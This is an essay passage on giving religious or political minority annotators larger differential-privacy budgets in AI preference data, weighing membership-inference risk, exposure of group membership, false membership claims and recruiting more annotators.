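Suppose an attacker starts with a fifty-fifty guess about whether Maria's labels were in the training data. With δ = 0, the attacker can be right at most 62% of the time at ε = 0.5. At ε = 4.5, the limit is 98.9%, so the guarantee provides almost no protection against this attack.

These limits are the same for everyone with the same ε, however unusual their data are, but actual attacks come closer to the limit for some people than for others. Ferry and colleagues report that minority groups often face greater privacy risks. For example, when a company publishes explanations of a model's decisions, outliers and minority examples that the model generalises poorly to are more exposed. Giving minority annotators a larger budget would therefore raise the limit for the people most likely to be affected by the increase.

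Boenisch and colleagues measured the effect of different budgets with a membership inference attack on CIFAR-10. They scored the attack by the probability that it ranks a random training image above a random non-training image, so guessing scores 0.5. The attack scored 0.537 for images with ε = 10 and 0.581 for images with ε = 20, both close to guessing despite very large budgets. The practical risk can thus be far below the formal limit, although this experiment assigned budgets evenly across ordinary images and didn't single out unusual ones.

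The Sample method carries an extra risk for a minority. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) found that a person's exposure under this method depends on other people's budgets. The average batch size is fixed, so if many people choose strict budgets and enter batches less often, the system must draw the others more often. It adjusts the noise to keep everyone's stated ε and δ, but that pair is only one point on a curve, and two systems that match at that point can leak different amounts at others.

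Kaiser and colleagues calculated the attacker's advantage, which is the rate of correct identifications minus the rate of false alarms. For people with ε = 8, it ranged from about 0.15 to 0.4 depending on everyone else's budgets. It was highest when most other people had much smaller budgets, as would be the case for a minority given a larger one. In experiments, the effect was statistically significant in nine of ten settings. They chose a very small δ of 10⁻¹² to make the effect easier to measure, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use.

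Someone could also create this situation deliberately. Kaiser and colleagues kept a target record at ε = 32 and lowered everyone else's budget from 32 to 4. In a test on 1,000 credit card records, this made 62% of the targets more vulnerable, without breaking anyone's formal guarantee. A group of annotators could try this by all requesting strong privacy.

A company can largely avoid this problem by using the Scale method, in which a person's protection depends only on the ratio of the noise to their own clipping bound. Kaiser and colleagues also propose adding to the guarantee a third number that limits how far a person's risk can differ from what it would be if everyone had the same budget.

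The more general reply to the privacy objection is to ask for each annotator's consent. Some members of a minority may gladly accept weaker privacy in return for more influence, and others may not. Boenisch and colleagues warn that companies could nudge people into weak protection. They suggest offering a simple choice between high, medium and low privacy, with a body such as an ethics committee setting the privacy budget for each level.

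But letting annotators choose their own budgets could reduce a minority's influence. People with stigmatised views have more reason than most to ask for strong privacy, which means a smaller budget. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy on a class fell from 55% to 26% when its budget was half that of the other classes. If a company drops the people with the strictest budgets, as in Cyffers and Ziani's alternative, the group loses all its influence.

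### The company has to know who belongs

A company needs a list of a religious minority's members to give them ε = 4.5. Protecting that list with differential privacy, along with the labels, would defeat the purpose of the larger budget.

Cyffers and Ziani give a short proof. Suppose the guarantee treats a person's budget as part of their private record, and the smallest budget anyone has is 0.5. Replacing Maria's record with one that has ε = 0.5 can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^0.5. Replacing that second record with any other can change the probability by at most the same factor. So under any algorithm that satisfies the guarantee, no change to Maria's record can change a probability by more than a factor of e, and her effective budget is at most 1, whatever the company promised her group.

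Most researchers therefore treat the budgets as fixed and known. The guarantee then limits what others can learn from Maria's labels but doesn't hide that she has the larger budget. If the company has announced which group receives it, anyone who knows her budget can tell that she belongs to that group.

Boenisch and colleagues recognise the problem, giving the example of a medical dataset in which people's choice of budget might hint at whether they have cancer. They reply that only the company training the model needs to know the budgets, and it already holds the data. An outsider who sees only the finished model would find it hard to work out anyone's budget. In their own attack, they trained more than 1,500 models to detect a difference between two groups of images, but the groups still overlapped too much to classify a single image reliably.

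This reply is reasonable for outsiders, but it doesn't help if someone steals the list or a government demands it. Boenisch and colleagues also describe a scheme that assigns budgets partly at random, so that a large budget doesn't prove anything about its owner, but some people who asked for strong privacy then get weak privacy by chance. Basing budgets on something already public, such as the country in which an annotator was hired, would be safer. This works for national and some language minorities but not for most religious or political ones.

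### Lying about preferences and lying about membership

A larger budget also weakens the limit on what an annotator can gain by misreporting her preferences. A false report can multiply her expected utility by at most 1.65 at ε = 0.5 and by at most 90 at ε = 4.5, which is too high a limit to be useful in practice.

Annotators could also lie about belonging to the minority group. Differential privacy limits what someone can gain by misreporting only the information that the guarantee protects. If the budgets are fixed and known, the guarantee doesn't protect group membership, so the limit doesn't apply to false claims of membership. If the guarantee did protect membership, Cyffers and Ziani's proof would rule out giving the minority a larger budget.

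Suppose the company pools all the votes and weights each by the annotator's privacy budget, 4.5 for minority annotators and 0.5 for the rest. All 1,000 minority annotators prefer answer A and the other 9,000 prefer B, so the vote is tied at 4,500 each. If 100 of the 9,000 falsely claim to belong to the minority and still vote for B, their combined weight rises from 50 to 450, and B wins by 4,900 to 4,500.

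A separate model for the minority isn't safe either. With 100 false members, support for A within the group falls from 100% to 91%. With more than 1,000, B wins the group's vote. That would take about 11% of the majority, which is a lot of people for a conspiracy. But if the company also pays people extra for accepting weaker privacy, that many might claim membership just for the money.

A company could check membership in a minority group by testing whether someone speaks a language, but it can hardly test whether she holds a religious belief. Stricter checks also require collecting more sensitive evidence. The company could avoid checking membership by offering larger budgets to anyone who wants them, but the extra influence would then go to people who care little about privacy, whatever group they belong to.

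### Recruiting more annotators instead

The noise in a group's average depends on n times ε, so hiring nine times as many members reduces it as much as a budget nine times as large. Hiring more members also reduces sampling error, which a larger budget can't do. The table compares three ways to reach nε = 4,500. The last column assumes that all the group's real members agree, and shows how many false members would have to prefer the other answer to tie the group's vote.

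| Minority annotators | ε | Sampling error | Attacker is right at most | False members needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 1.6 points | 98.9% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1.5 | 0.9 points | 81.8% | 3,000 |
| 9,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 points | 62.2% | 9,000 |

Recruiting is better on every measure except cost. If each annotator costs $50 (an invented figure), the second option costs an extra $100,000 and the third an extra $400,000. Finding 8,000 more people from one minority would also be very hard. PRISM had only 1,500 annotators in total, and some groups don't have 8,000 more members who are willing to take part.

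Recruiting more minority annotators still leaves open how much say the minority should have. With 9,000 annotators on each side, the minority again has half the vote in a pooled model. The company still has to identify members of the group to hire them, and paid work also attracts false claims of membership. But a false member now has the same privacy budget and weight as everyone else, so each lie does less damage. Asking the existing 1,000 minority annotators for more labels would be cheaper, but it is a poor substitute because annotator-level privacy has to hide everything each person contributes.

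A company with limited money also has to decide which judgements to buy. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied this for systems in which an AI model predicts most people's choices from their profiles and humans label only some of the comparisons. Their method scores each possible question by how much a human label should improve the training data. The estimated benefit of asking person i about comparison j is approximately proportional to

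$$s_{ij}\times w_i\times (U_i+0.5)^{\rho-1}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the expected error of the AI's prediction, and $w_i$ is a weight that the company can raise for a chosen group. $U_i$ measures how well the training data currently represent the person, from 0 to 1. A negative ρ gives priority to people whose preferences the data represent poorly. At ρ = −5, for example, a question to someone with $U_i = 0.77$ counts about 58% more than an otherwise similar question to someone with $U_i = 0.87$.

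Ding and colleagues tested the method on simulated people and made a random tenth of them the priority group. With ρ = 1, doubling that group's weight directed more than a third of the human labels to it and improved its score by 9 to 10 points. People outside the group who were already badly represented received fewer labels. Setting ρ to −5 reduced both this harm and the priority group's gain.

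They then trained chatbots on the resulting data. With human labels for only 20% of the comparisons, the method achieved 75–86% of the average improvement from labelling all of them. The choice of whom to prioritise made little difference to the finished models, and choosing informative questions mattered more. Across four settings of the weight and ρ, scores for people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points on the two datasets tested.

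A real minority might benefit more from priority than a random tenth of the population, which shares no distinctive preferences. The experiments didn't use differential privacy, but the method should suit private training fairly well because it chooses all its questions before seeing any answers. The choice of questions therefore reveals nothing about the new labels, though it does depend on people's profiles, which the company would still have to protect.

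If a group has enough potential recruits, it makes sense to recruit first and raise the budget only if the noise is still too large. In the example above, tripling the group to 3,000 people lowers the budget it needs from 4.5 to 1.5. For a group of a few hundred people worldwide, a larger budget may be the only option, and its members should decide whether the extra influence is worth the risk.
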